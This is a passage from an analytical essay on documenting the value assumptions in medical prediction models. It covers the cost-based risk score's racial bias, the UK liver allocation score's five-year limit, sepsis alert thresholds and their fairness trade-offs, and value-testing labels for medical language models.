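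| Target | Share of all spending captured | Share of all active chronic conditions captured | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

When the model predicts chronic conditions instead of total spending, the patients it selects account for about four percentage points less of the spending and about four points more of the illness. The share of them who are Black nearly doubles. A developer who looked only at predictive accuracy would see three similar models and might pick the one with the most convenient data.

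Spending had some justification as a target, because the programme existed partly to save money and insurers already had the figures. But the programme's real purpose was to help the patients who would benefit most from it, and the target relied on two substitutions. Health systems substituted need for benefit, assuming that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and the developer then substituted spending for need. Predicting chronic conditions corrects only the second substitution. A very sick patient may gain little from an extra nurse, and none of the three targets would show this.

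Doctors had the final say on enrolment but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have made it 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, which covered about 3.7 million patients, and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

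Later authors have mostly accepted the finding and asked how far it extends. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) cautions that it concerns one algorithm at one medical centre. The manufacturer's replication largely resolves the concern about the single centre, but it does not show whether the finding applies to other companies' products. The evidence on those is indirect, and comes from a Society of Actuaries evaluation that judged the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. Ng, Kapur and colleagues (2022), in *The AI life cycle*, add that the harm can compound, because patients whom the score misses receive less care and their records then become training data for the next model. They infer this from the mechanism and do not measure it.

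A moral assumption statement for the score could have contained this entry:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| The choice | We want to find the patients who would benefit most from extra support. We predict total medical spending over the next year instead. |
| The alternatives | Avoidable spending; active chronic conditions; an index of illness and spending |
| Who gains and who loses | Health systems find more of their costliest patients. Patients who get less care than they need rank too low. At the automatic cut-off, Black patients have 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. |
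| The reason | The programme should save money, claims data include spending for everyone, and other companies use the same target. |
| Who decided | Name and role at the manufacturer; name and role at the hospital that adopted the score |

The reasons come from Obermeyer and colleagues' explanation of why spending seemed sensible, and the manufacturer would have to confirm them. Even without the figures on race, a hospital would have learned from the first line that a score it used to measure need actually measured spending.

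### Five years of survival in place of a lifetime

The UK's method of allocating donor livers was designed more deliberately, and much of the design process is public, but it still had problems with the third question, the period. In November 2013, NHS Blood and Transplant, which is responsible for organ allocation, set up a working unit to compare ways of offering livers. The unit had to recommend the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation that compared three options with the existing system, under which each transplant unit chose among its own patients. Allocation by need puts the sickest patients first, allocation by utility favours those likely to live longest after a transplant, and allocation by benefit compares each patient's prospects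 with and without the liver. In the simulation, allocation by benefit reduced deaths on the list and gave the most years of life across the population, and the working unit recommended it in November 2014.

The result was the Transplant Benefit Score, which NHS Blood and Transplant introduced in March 2018 for livers from brain-dead donors. Hospitals still choose the recipients of livers from donors whose circulation has stopped. According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, the score uses 21 facts about the recipient and seven about the donor. Unlike the American spending score, it tries to estimate benefit directly. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the aims as more years of life from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

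But the score does not count all those years. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, explains that its designers lacked longer-term data and used five years of follow-up. In simplified form:

Benefit = expected years alive with the liver − expected years alive without it, counting only the first five years in each case.

Suppose a 30-year-old would live for 35 more years with a transplant and three without, and a 65-year-old would live for 12 more years with a transplant and one without. Over their lifetimes, the younger patient would gain 32 years and the older patient 11. Within the five-year limit, the younger patient would gain two years and the older patient four, so the older patient comes first.

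The time limit alone does not favour older patients. If both patients would die after one year without a transplant, both would gain four years within the limit, and the younger patient's 23 extra years would not count. An older patient moves ahead when the score also predicts a worse outcome without the transplant. A modelling study by Attia and colleagues (2024), quoted in PSC Support's statement, found that the score predicted greater benefit as age increased. Some older patients who were too well to meet the UK's minimum criteria for the list had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with severe disease. The time limit and the weight given to age are therefore two decisions and need separate entries. Extending the limit might not be enough to remove the disadvantage to younger patients if the weight on age stayed the same.

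BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients waited an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues argue in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that some younger patients seem unable to get a transplant however ill they become. The patient organisations also object that the score measures survival and ignores quality of life. One patient described constant itching that made sleep almost impossible. Such a symptom can ruin years of someone's life without adding much to their predicted risk of death.

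NHS Blood and Transplant replied to the BBC that it has to make difficult decisions and that the system saves lives, but its own figures only partly support the second claim. Its *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025) reports that, before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, so the best years were clearly better than before, though the worst was slightly worse. A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the score's effect from other changes, including the pandemic, when the authority suspended offers to named patients for more than three months.

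A better defence is that after 2018, livers shifted from younger to older patients and death rates became more equal across ages. A scheme that gives people of every age a similar chance of surviving the wait can reasonably be called fair, even if it gives up some years of life that younger recipients would have gained. But this is a different goal from maximising years of life, and a statement would have to record which goal takes priority when they conflict.

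Since the score was introduced, the authority has updated the estimates behind it, in October 2022, and stopped counting whether a patient was already in hospital, in May 2023. A committee then reviewed the whole scheme. PSC Support's *NLOS: Our Response to the Review* (2025) describes the committee's draft report, which recommended a score based on need that includes quality of life and does not use age without adjustment. The draft also proposed an appeals process and a tool for calculating priority scores. Manas (2025) announced in the December *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, published in July 2026, still describes the Transplant Benefit Score as the method in use. PSC Support complains that changes agreed earlier had waited more than five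 years.

An entry for the five-year limit might have read:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| The choice | We want the most years of life from each liver. The score counts only the first five years after the decision. |
| The alternatives | A ten-year limit; a lifetime estimate that extrapolates from shorter follow-up |
| Who gains and who loses | Patients likely to die soon without a transplant move up, including many older patients. Younger patients get no credit for years after the fifth, and some will wait longer. |
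| The reason | We have too little data on survival beyond five years. We will revisit the limit when we have ten years of follow-up. |
| Who decided | The Liver Advisory Group, on the working unit's advice; name and role of whoever set the limit |

The alternatives and the promise to revisit the limit are invented. Such a promise matters whenever the reason for a limit is temporary. The patient organisations point out that longer-term data now exist, so the original justification has weakened while the limit remains.

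An entry like this should also be public. Primc (2026), in *Beyond generic principles*, argues that a patient may reasonably consent to an opaque but accurate model when deciding whether to accept an organ. A model used to allocate organs needs to be more explainable, even if that makes it somewhat less accurate, because an organ given to one patient is unavailable to everyone else on the list.

### Spending a fixed data budget

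Choices about data can also work against the goal. In Holm's example of a depression model, records about men cost more than records about women. To add numbers to the example, suppose the team has $60,000, and a record costs $10 for a woman and $20 for a man. The team can buy 2,000 records about each sex, or 4,000 about women and 1,000 about men. The table gives invented results for 10,000 future patients, half of them women.

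| Records bought | Women classified correctly | Men classified correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 women, 2,000 men | 4,000 (80%) | 3,950 (79%) | 7,950 |
| 4,000 women, 1,000 men | 4,200 (84%) | 3,850 (77%) | 8,050 |

Compared with the equal split, the larger dataset gives 200 more correct results for women and 100 fewer for men, a net gain of 100. The higher total also benefits a developer who advertises a single accuracy figure. If the health service wanted the model because doctors were missing depression in men, the larger dataset would improve overall accuracy but make that problem harder to solve.

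The larger dataset might not even be more accurate overall. Extra records usually help less as a dataset grows, so the loss for men could exceed the gain for women. On the other hand, records about women also teach the model about symptoms that both sexes share, which would limit the loss for men. The team can check by buying a few hundred records of each kind and measuring how accuracy changes as it adds more. Its entry could then be short:

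"We bought 2,000 records about women and 2,000 about men. We could have bought 4,000 and 1,000 for the same money. Our pilot suggested that the unequal split would give 200 more correct results for women and 100 fewer for men in every 10,000 patients. We chose the equal split because we built the tool to find depression that doctors miss in men. The clinical lead approved it after consulting two patient representatives."

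The origin of the records matters as well as their number. Ng and colleagues observe that developers often use the most convenient data rather than the most suitable, and they recommend publishing the original purpose of any dataset. They also recommend disclosing who supplied the labels, since trainees and experienced clinicians may label the same cases very differently. Most of this information fits in a datasheet, which the entry can reference.

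### Assumptions that nobody noticed

A developer can weigh up a data budget because the prices make it obvious that there is a choice. Other assumptions are harder to see. When most of an industry predicts spending, a new developer may do the same without realising it is a choice, and so be unable to list the alternatives. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the bias as something that can arise inadvertently from reasonable choices. A statement based only on the decisions developers remembered making would have missed it.

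Fixed questions help because they are asked even when nobody suspects a problem. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) includes a question about whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. A developer who believed that spending measures need could answer yes. Developers would find it harder to dismiss an instruction to name another plausible target, train a model on it, and report how the selected patients differ. The manufacturer of the spending score could probably have made this comparison before the study, since its own data were good enough to confirm the bias afterwards.

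The comparison need not require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) revisited the choice between spending and illness as the target, using a method called AEquity. A sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the less biased target. But someone still had to supply the candidate targets and decide to compare patients by race. The 2022 checklist has a similar limit. Its example is the spending score, so its question about proxies draws on a problem researchers had already found, and such questions are more useful for catching known mistakes than new ones.

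Outside readers can catch some of the others. In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Kusner and Loftus recommend developing algorithms with the people they are likely to affect. They also ask modellers to state their assumptions about things they could not observe. For example, if a model of health need has no data on access to care, its makers should say how access might affect costs and differ between ethnic groups. A patient who had struggled to get appointments could probably have raised that point without knowing any statistics.

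Such readers need data as well as documents. Obermeyer and colleagues had no contact with the manufacturer until they finished their analysis, but they had the scores, the inputs and data on the patients' later health. With only a written description of the target, they could have suspected a problem but not measured it. The doctors in the programme saw individual patients and corrected little of the bias, perhaps because the bias only becomes clear across thousands of records. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that the doctors may not have known a low score could reflect undertreatment, and that ethics teams may not have known how to test for it.

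In the liver case, the designers knew about the five-year limit, and outside researchers and patient organisations later made its consequences for younger patients a public issue. An assumption can be on record for years before anyone works out who loses by it, so the statement's list of developer checks should show whether anyone compared the target with the outcome for each group of patients. If nobody did, a hospital can run the comparison on its own patients before it relies on the score.

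## Recording the alert threshold and who bears the errors

Once a hospital is satisfied with the target, someone still has to set the alert threshold. Choosing a threshold means judging how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, even if the person choosing sees it as a technical setting. The entry for the threshold should state that judgment and who made it.

### The price of a missed case

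Suppose a hospital admits 10,000 patients, 500 of whom develop sepsis, and has to choose between two thresholds for its alert. All the numbers are invented.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cases caught | 400 | 300 |
| Cases missed | 100 | 200 |
| False alerts | 1,900 | 570 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| False alert rate | 20% | 6% |
| Positive predictive value | 17% | 34% |

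The lower threshold catches 100 more cases but raises 1,330 more false alerts, or 13.3 per extra case. A hospital that chooses it is treating a missed case as at least 13.3 times as bad as a false alert, while one that chooses the higher threshold is treating it as at most 13.3 times as bad.

Comparing two thresholds gives only an upper or lower limit on the maximum number of false alerts a hospital will accept to catch one more case. Suppose the supplier had also tested a middle threshold, which caught 360 cases with 1,070 false alerts. Moving from the higher threshold to the middle one adds 8.3 false alerts per extra case caught, and moving from the middle one to the lower one adds 20.8. A hospital that chose the middle threshold would be setting its maximum somewhere between those figures. Suppliers should therefore report counts at several thresholds.

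Overall accuracy doesn't show how each threshold trades missed cases against false alerts. The higher threshold classifies 92% of patients correctly and the lower one 80%, but a model that never raised an alert would be right about 95% of patients. Accuracy counts a missed case and a false alert as equally bad, which few doctors would accept for sepsis.

Weighing missed cases against false alerts requires knowing how much harm each does. The harm of a missed case is the difference an alert would have made, so it is small if nurses would have spotted the infection within minutes anyway. The harm of a false alert depends partly on who receives it. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes a system that sent alerts to nurses, who decided whether to tell a doctor and did so about 55% of the time. A false alert that a nurse dismisses at the bedside does less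 harm than one that interrupts a doctor, so a hospital that changes who gets the alerts may have reason to change the threshold too.

Giving every false alert the same weight is also a simplification, because staff respond less as alerts multiply. Suppose nurses act on every alert at the higher threshold but ignore a quarter of them, roughly at random, at the lower one. They would then act on 300 of the 400 cases flagged, the same number as at the higher threshold, and the hospital would have 1,330 more false alerts.

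### From a price to a threshold

If the score is a calibrated probability, a hospital can decide how many extra false alarms it will accept to catch one more case of sepsis, then calculate the threshold from that number. Calibrated means, for example, that about 10 in every 100 patients with a score of 10% turn out to have sepsis.

Take a patient whose probability of sepsis is p. An alert has a 1 − p chance of being false, so its expected harm is (1 − p) × the harm of a false alert. Without an alert, the expected harm is p × the harm of a missed case. The threshold is the probability at which these are equal:

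p / (1 − p) = harm of a false alert / harm of a missed case

The left side is the odds of sepsis. If a missed case is 9 times as bad as a false alert, the ratio is 1:9 and the threshold is 10%. At 1:19 the threshold is 5%, and at 1:13.3 it is 7%. The 7% matches the invented hospital's figures, since 100 of the 1,430 extra patients flagged at the lower threshold had sepsis.

Part of the ratio depends on facts about treatment. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that prevents a tenth of heart attacks but causes a serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. If a heart attack and the side effect are equally bad, the drug is worth taking for people whose risk of a heart attack is 10% or more, because at 10% it prevents as many heart attacks as it causes side effects. If it prevented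 a fifth of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%. Trials can measure the drug's effect and the rate of side effects, but someone has to judge whether the two harms are equally bad.

Specialists disagree widely about where to set an alert threshold. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. In discussions, clinicians from several countries gave reasonable thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%. A surgeon using the 5% threshold accepts up to 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour treated, compared with up to 1.5 at 40%. Because specialists accept such different trade-offs, a hospital can't assume that the supplier's threshold reflects its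 own priorities.

Decision curve analysis, a method from 2006, uses the same ratio to compare models and thresholds. It measures net benefit, for which *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives this formula, where n is the number of patients:

Net benefit = correct alerts / n − (false alerts / n) × p / (1 − p)

The last term converts false alerts into the same unit as cases caught. For the lower threshold at a ratio of 1:19, net benefit is 400/10,000 − (1,900/10,000) × 1/19, or 0.030. This is the same net benefit as catching 300 of the 500 cases with no false alerts. The table gives the results for both thresholds and for two policies that need no model.

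| Harm ratio | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Alert for everyone | Alert for no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:19 | 0.030 | 0.027 | 0 | 0 |
| 1:9 | 0.019 | 0.024 | −0.056 | 0 |

A hospital that considers a missed case 19 times as bad as a false alert should choose the lower threshold, and one that considers it 9 times as bad should choose the higher one. Both hospitals are better off with the model than without it. A full decision curve repeats the calculation over a range of ratios, setting the alert threshold to match each one. Vickers and colleagues recommend a model if it has the highest net benefit across all the ratios that a reasonable doctor or patient might hold. A hospital buying a model can also use the curve without sharing the supplier's values.

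### The Epic sepsis model

These formulas need a calibrated probability, but the score behind the best-known sepsis alert isn't one. Epic Systems, a US supplier of health records software, released its first sepsis model in 2018. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes. MedCity News (2021) reported that hospitals could choose which score triggered an alert.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The researchers set the alert threshold at a score of 6, which is within Epic's recommended range according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. At that threshold, the model caught 843 sepsis cases, missed 1,709, and raised false alerts in 6,128 other hospitalisations, about 7.3 for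 each case caught.

Even that figure overstates how useful the alerts were, because doctors had often started treatment already. Only 183 of the patients the alerts caught had not received antibiotics in time. If an alert could have helped only those patients, the hospital would have had to accept about 37 unhelpful alerts for each helpful one. MedCity News also quotes one observer who thought the alerts caused "moral distress" among nurses, who wondered at each warning whether they were failing the patient.

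A different threshold would not have fixed this. The model's area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, was 0.63. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and it disputed the study. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined the outcome being predicted. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition with less clinical meaning.

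The 2021 figures are for the first version of Epic's model. Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the first version at every site. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, so a hospital should check which one it has.

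Choosing a threshold is more worthwhile with the new version, but no simpler. Wong and colleagues found the score at which the model caught 60% of cases in each health system.

| Health system | Score needed | False alert rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 6% | 25% |
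| MetroHealth | 35 | 4% | 20% |

If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch far fewer than 60% of its cases. A hospital that takes its threshold from another hospital or from the supplier can't assume it will get the same trade-off.

A hospital also cannot use the odds formula to convert these scores into the number of false alerts it accepts to catch one more case. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. In their Massachusetts health system, a threshold of 9 caught 82% of cases with a false alert rate of 19%, much like the lower threshold in the invented hospital. A hospital has to find the number by counting, for example by checking how many past patients whose highest score was just above the threshold had sepsis. If 1 in 15 did,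 the hospital is accepting 14 false alerts to catch one more case at that threshold.

The result also depends on what the hospital counts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) applied a threshold of 25, which Epic suggests for a first evaluation, to 31,951 hospitalisations near Boston. When they counted each hospitalisation once, there were about 6 false alerts for every correct one. When they counted each prediction and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, there were 24. A nurse who answers repeated alerts about the same patient would find the second figure more realistic.

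Hospitals often mute an alert for some hours after it sounds, which should reduce the alert burden. In a simulation by Tuttle and colleagues, muting for eight hours lowered the prediction-level AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that early false alerts silenced later ones that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis. The muting rule can therefore cause missed cases, as the threshold can, so it belongs in the same entry.

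### Dividing the errors between groups

Hospital-wide totals do not show which patients bear the errors. Suppose half of the 10,000 invented patients are 65 or over, and sepsis is more common in that half. At the lower threshold, the model has a sensitivity of 80% and a false alert rate of 20% in both age groups.

| | 65 and over | Under 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Cases | 350 | 150 |
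| Cases caught | 280 | 120 |
| False alerts | 930 | 970 |
| Positive predictive value | 23% | 11% |

The alert is fair in one sense, since a patient with sepsis has the same chance of being flagged at any age. But an alert for an older patient is correct about twice as often as one for a younger patient. If nurses notice, they may take alerts for younger patients less seriously, and younger patients with sepsis would then be less likely than older ones to have their alerts acted on, despite the equal sensitivity.

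If the hospital wanted the same share of alerts to be correct in both groups while still catching 80% of cases in each, the false alert rates would have to be 28.6% for older patients and 11.8% for younger ones. In each group, 17% of alerts would then be correct. Older patients would get 400 more false alerts and younger patients 400 fewer.

The conflict follows from simple arithmetic. The number of correct alerts is the number of cases × sensitivity. Dividing false alerts by correct alerts gives (1 − PPV) / PPV, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, combines these relationships into one equation, in which r is the share of the group that has the condition:

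False alert rate = r / (1 − r) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

If two groups have different case rates, a model with the same predictive value and sensitivity in both must have different false alert rates, unless it never raises a false alert.

In practice, a hospital has fewer options than the equation allows. Setting a group's threshold to catch 80% of its cases also fixes that group's false alert rate, because the same threshold determines both. To make alerts for younger patients more reliable, the hospital would normally have to raise their threshold and miss more of their cases. It might need a different model to reach the false alert rates that give both groups equal predictive value at 80% sensitivity.

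Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to receive a high-risk label. The company behind the score replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were right, which was possible because the recorded rates of reoffending differed, at 51% among Black defendants in the data and 39% among White defendants.

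The same mathematics applies in medicine, but the errors have different consequences. A high score can lengthen a defendant's sentence, so false alerts cause most of the harm. A sepsis alert brings a nurse to the bedside, and the worst error is usually a missed case, which is a reason to prioritize equal sensitivity in a sepsis model. For a model that leads to surgery or the withdrawal of treatment, equal false alert rates may matter more.

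The second Epic model shows how unevenly errors can fall when a hospital uses one threshold for everyone. Tuttle and colleagues report these results by age at a score of 25:

| Age | Case rate | Sensitivity | False alert rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 0.8% | 23% |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 59% | 8.9% | 16% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 32.2% | 14% |

The model missed about two-thirds of the youngest patients with sepsis and flagged almost a third of the oldest patients without it. The figure for the youngest patients is imprecise because only 54 of them had sepsis. Still, a hospital that saw only the overall sensitivity of 62% would not know how much it varied by age.

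Tuttle and colleagues describe performance as similar across racial groups, and by some measures it was. Sensitivity was 63% for White patients and 60% for Black patients, and positive predictive value was 14% and 16%. But the case rates were 3.9% and 1.9%, so the false alert rates had to differ, and they were 15.3% for White patients and 6.0% for Black patients. Readers who see "similar performance" in a supplier's document should therefore ask which measure the supplier compared.

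Separate thresholds can even out some of these differences, but they also mean weighing missed cases against false alerts differently in each group. The depression model that Holm imagines would need different thresholds for men and women to equalise error rates. If the score is calibrated, choosing 0.4 for men and 0.5 for women would mean treating a missed case as 1.5 times as bad as a false alert in men, but only equally bad in women. This might be defensible if doctors are less likely to notice depression in men later on. Without such a reason, women could fairly object that their missed cases are given less weight.

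Net benefit does not resolve the question either. At a ratio of 1:19, the invented alert has a net benefit of 0.046 for older patients and 0.014 for younger ones. The gap arises mostly because sepsis is more common among older patients, though it could be misread as the model favouring them. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) argues that the usual formula is inadequate for comparing groups, and notes that treating nobody would score 0 in every group, however ill its members were. It proposes a version that accounts for how much treatment helps and allows each group its own treatment effect and threshold, but someone would still have to supply those values.

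The fairness measure can't be chosen by calculation, so the entry should give the case rate, sensitivity, false alert rate and predictive value for each group, and say which measure the team put first. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a children's hospital in Toronto where a clinician who sponsors each project helps define the model's fairness goal, and the team may set different thresholds for different groups. The hospital's records don't include race or ethnicity, so its developers can't check the model for those groups, and an entry should say so.

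### Showing a score instead of an alert

A developer can avoid choosing a threshold by displaying the score and leaving the decision to the clinician. The main argument for this is that the right threshold differs between patients. Vickers and colleagues contrast a patient with school-age children, who wants to find any lethal cancer while it is curable, with one who dislikes invasive procedures. The first might want a biopsy at a risk of 3% and the second only at 15%, so any fixed threshold would go against the preference of at least one of them. Gundersen and Bærøe (2022) warn more generally, in *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, that patients can lose the chance to apply their own values if a designer has already fixed those values in the system.

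This argument is strongest for decisions that a doctor and patient make together with time to talk, such as whether to have a biopsy. It is much weaker for sepsis. Nobody on a busy ward can watch a score that changes every 15 minutes for every patient, so something has to prompt the nurse to look. Colouring high scores red or sorting patients by risk still creates a threshold, either at the score where the colour changes or at the point where the nurse stops reading the list.

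A score is also useful only if the clinician knows what it means. A nurse could easily read an Epic score of 60 as a 60% risk. Experience may not correct the mistake because, as *Augmentation or erosion* notes, clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and can't judge calibration across a whole population. Even with a calibrated score, the clinician needs to know roughly what risk justifies action. Vickers and colleagues observe that a predicted risk of 40% could not inform a decision if nobody knew whether that was high or low.

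Passing the choice to clinicians also makes it harder to trace. One doctor may act at 5% and another at 20%, so a patient's treatment depends on who is on duty. The hospital would then have many thresholds and no record of them. A developer that shows only a score should still write an entry that gives the range of thresholds it considers reasonable, the expected errors at each end, and who is supposed to choose. The hospital could later compare that range with the thresholds its clinicians use.

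### Defaults and staffing limits

Many thresholds come from a statistical default, commonly the Youden index, which is sensitivity minus the false alert rate. Software can find the threshold that maximises the index without anyone discussing harms. Van Calster and colleagues object that maximising it treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important, which is almost never right in medicine, and implicitly sets the threshold at the case rate.

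In the invented hospital, for example, each extra case caught raises sensitivity by 1/500, and each extra false alert raises the false alert rate by 1/9,500, so 19 false alerts cancel out one extra case caught. If only 2% of patients had sepsis, it would take 49. The number rises as the disease becomes rarer, even though the harm from each error stays the same.

Different default methods can set very different alert thresholds for the same model. *An interpretable machine learning algorithm enables dynamic 48-hour mortality prediction* applied two of them to a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. The Youden index gave a threshold of 2.1%, with a sensitivity of 86% and alarms on 29% of patient days. The F1 score, which balances sensitivity against positive predictive value, gave a threshold of 20%, with a sensitivity of 44% and alarms on 4.5% of days. If the predictions are calibrated,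 the lower threshold implies that a missed death is about 47 times as bad as a false alarm, and the higher one implies that it is 4 times as bad. The researchers wanted to identify both very low and very high risks, so they had a use for two thresholds. A hospital that needed one alarm would have to choose between these weightings on other grounds, because neither formula shows which is right.

A default threshold can contradict its developers' stated reasoning. *Predicting Adverse ICU Outcomes from Admission-Time Frailty and Nocturnal Sleep Fragmentation* argues that missing a high-risk patient is worse than raising a false alarm. Its threshold of 0.54 came from the Youden index. If the model's scores are calibrated probabilities, this threshold implies that a false alarm is slightly worse than a missed patient. More than half the patients in the study had a bad outcome, which probably pushed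 the Youden threshold up. Calculating the relative weight the threshold gives to the two errors would have revealed the contradiction.

Another common default is 0.5, which treats the two errors as equally bad. The alert that patients get may also use a different rule. *Machine learning-based early detection of abnormal heart rate in critically ill patients* reports its models' performance at 0.5, but the working alert sounds when a patient's heart rate differs from the predicted rate by more than 10%. A buyer therefore could not rely on the published error rates to judge the working alert.

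Choosing a threshold to suit staffing is better than accepting a default, provided that someone records the reason. Yan and colleagues give clinical teams a table of alerts, sensitivity and predictive value at several thresholds. In their hypothetical example, one setting produces about 49 alerts a month and catches 75% of the patients who need attention, while another produces 7 alerts and catches 19%. A team with few specialists might reasonably choose the second. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* gives a real example from an emergency department, where the team set a threshold of 0.05 to avoid alert fatigue. The paper records this reason and reports that, as a result, sensitivity was 76%, below the 80% target.

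*From Sentiment to Signal* goes further and proposes agreeing on an alert budget with staff before training the model. In its example, a 20-bed intensive care unit accepts no more than two alerts a day, and at least one in three must call for action. Agreeing on the budget first protects nurses from a threshold that the developer chooses after seeing the results. But the unit could meet this budget with a model that missed most of its deteriorating patients, so the entry should also state how many missed cases the team expects.

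A threshold set by staff numbers is weak evidence of what a hospital values. The invented hospital might believe that a missed case is 30 times as bad as a false alert and still choose the higher threshold because its nurses could not handle more alerts. The ethical trade-off is then in the staffing budget, and the hospital can estimate its size. The lower threshold would add 1,430 alerts. If each takes a nurse 15 minutes, that is about 358 hours of work, or 3.6 hours for each extra case caught. If the 10,000 admissions represent a year, it is roughly a fifth of a full-time nurse's hours. The entry could truthfully give lack of staff as the reason for the higher threshold, but it should also give the 358 hours, the 100 extra cases the lower threshold would catch, and the name of whoever decided not to fund the extra time.

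## Measuring the value priorities of medical language models

A moral assumption statement can name the person who chose the threshold of a sepsis alert, even if that person only accepted a default. But a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give advice in every field of medicine, and nobody decided in advance how it should weigh each patient's refusal of treatment against each risk of death. Its developer can't list rejected alternatives for questions that nobody considered. The statement therefore needs an entry describing how the model resolves such conflicts, and writing it requires presenting the model with conflicts and recording its answers.

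Developers do make choices that influence those answers. Yu and colleagues describe two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text that the developer selects and filters. In the second, paid contractors write example answers and rank the model's attempts, and the developer trains the model towards the answers they preferred. Only about 40 contractors did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4. A statement could record who the contractors were and their instructions, but nobody could use this to predict what the model would recommend for a particular patient.

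Training on more patient records wouldn't remove the need for testing. Goldberg and colleagues, who proposed the VIM label, point out that records show what doctors did under their hospitals' incentives and time pressures, sometimes without a clear idea of what the patient wanted. A model trained on those records could reproduce the priorities behind those choices.

### The Values In the Model label

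The VIM label would add a section on value conflicts to a model's usual documentation. In it, the developer would declare whether the tool favours a particular party's interests, for example by maximising a hospital's fee income, and whether training led it to recommend more interventions. The section would also report tests on vignettes, short descriptions of cases in which values conflict, to show whether the tool leans towards aggressive or conservative treatment, whether it prioritises autonomy over preventing harm, and how much weight it gives to saving resources.

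The developer's statement and the tests can't replace each other, because tests may reveal tendencies the developer doesn't know about but can't reveal the developer's motives. For example, a tool that rarely recommends scans could give the same answers whether its developer wanted to cut costs or to spare patients needless procedures.

The label would also separate decisions driven by payment from decisions about the individual patient. Steering patients to a hospital's own services is a payment decision. Patient decisions cover how the tool weighs a patient's wishes against factors such as age, the severity and reversibility of the illness, and the quality of the years that remain. Some recommendations, like those in the back pain case, would need an entry under both headings.

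Goldberg and colleagues want clinicians, patients, insurers, public health experts, ethicists and policymakers to answer the same vignettes as the tool, so that their answers can be compared. The label could then show, for example, that the tool agreed with most insurers on 80 of 100 vignettes and with most patients on 55. This would tell a hospital whose judgement the tool resembles, but not what any one patient wants, since a tool that always matched the majority of patients would still give unwelcome advice to the minority.

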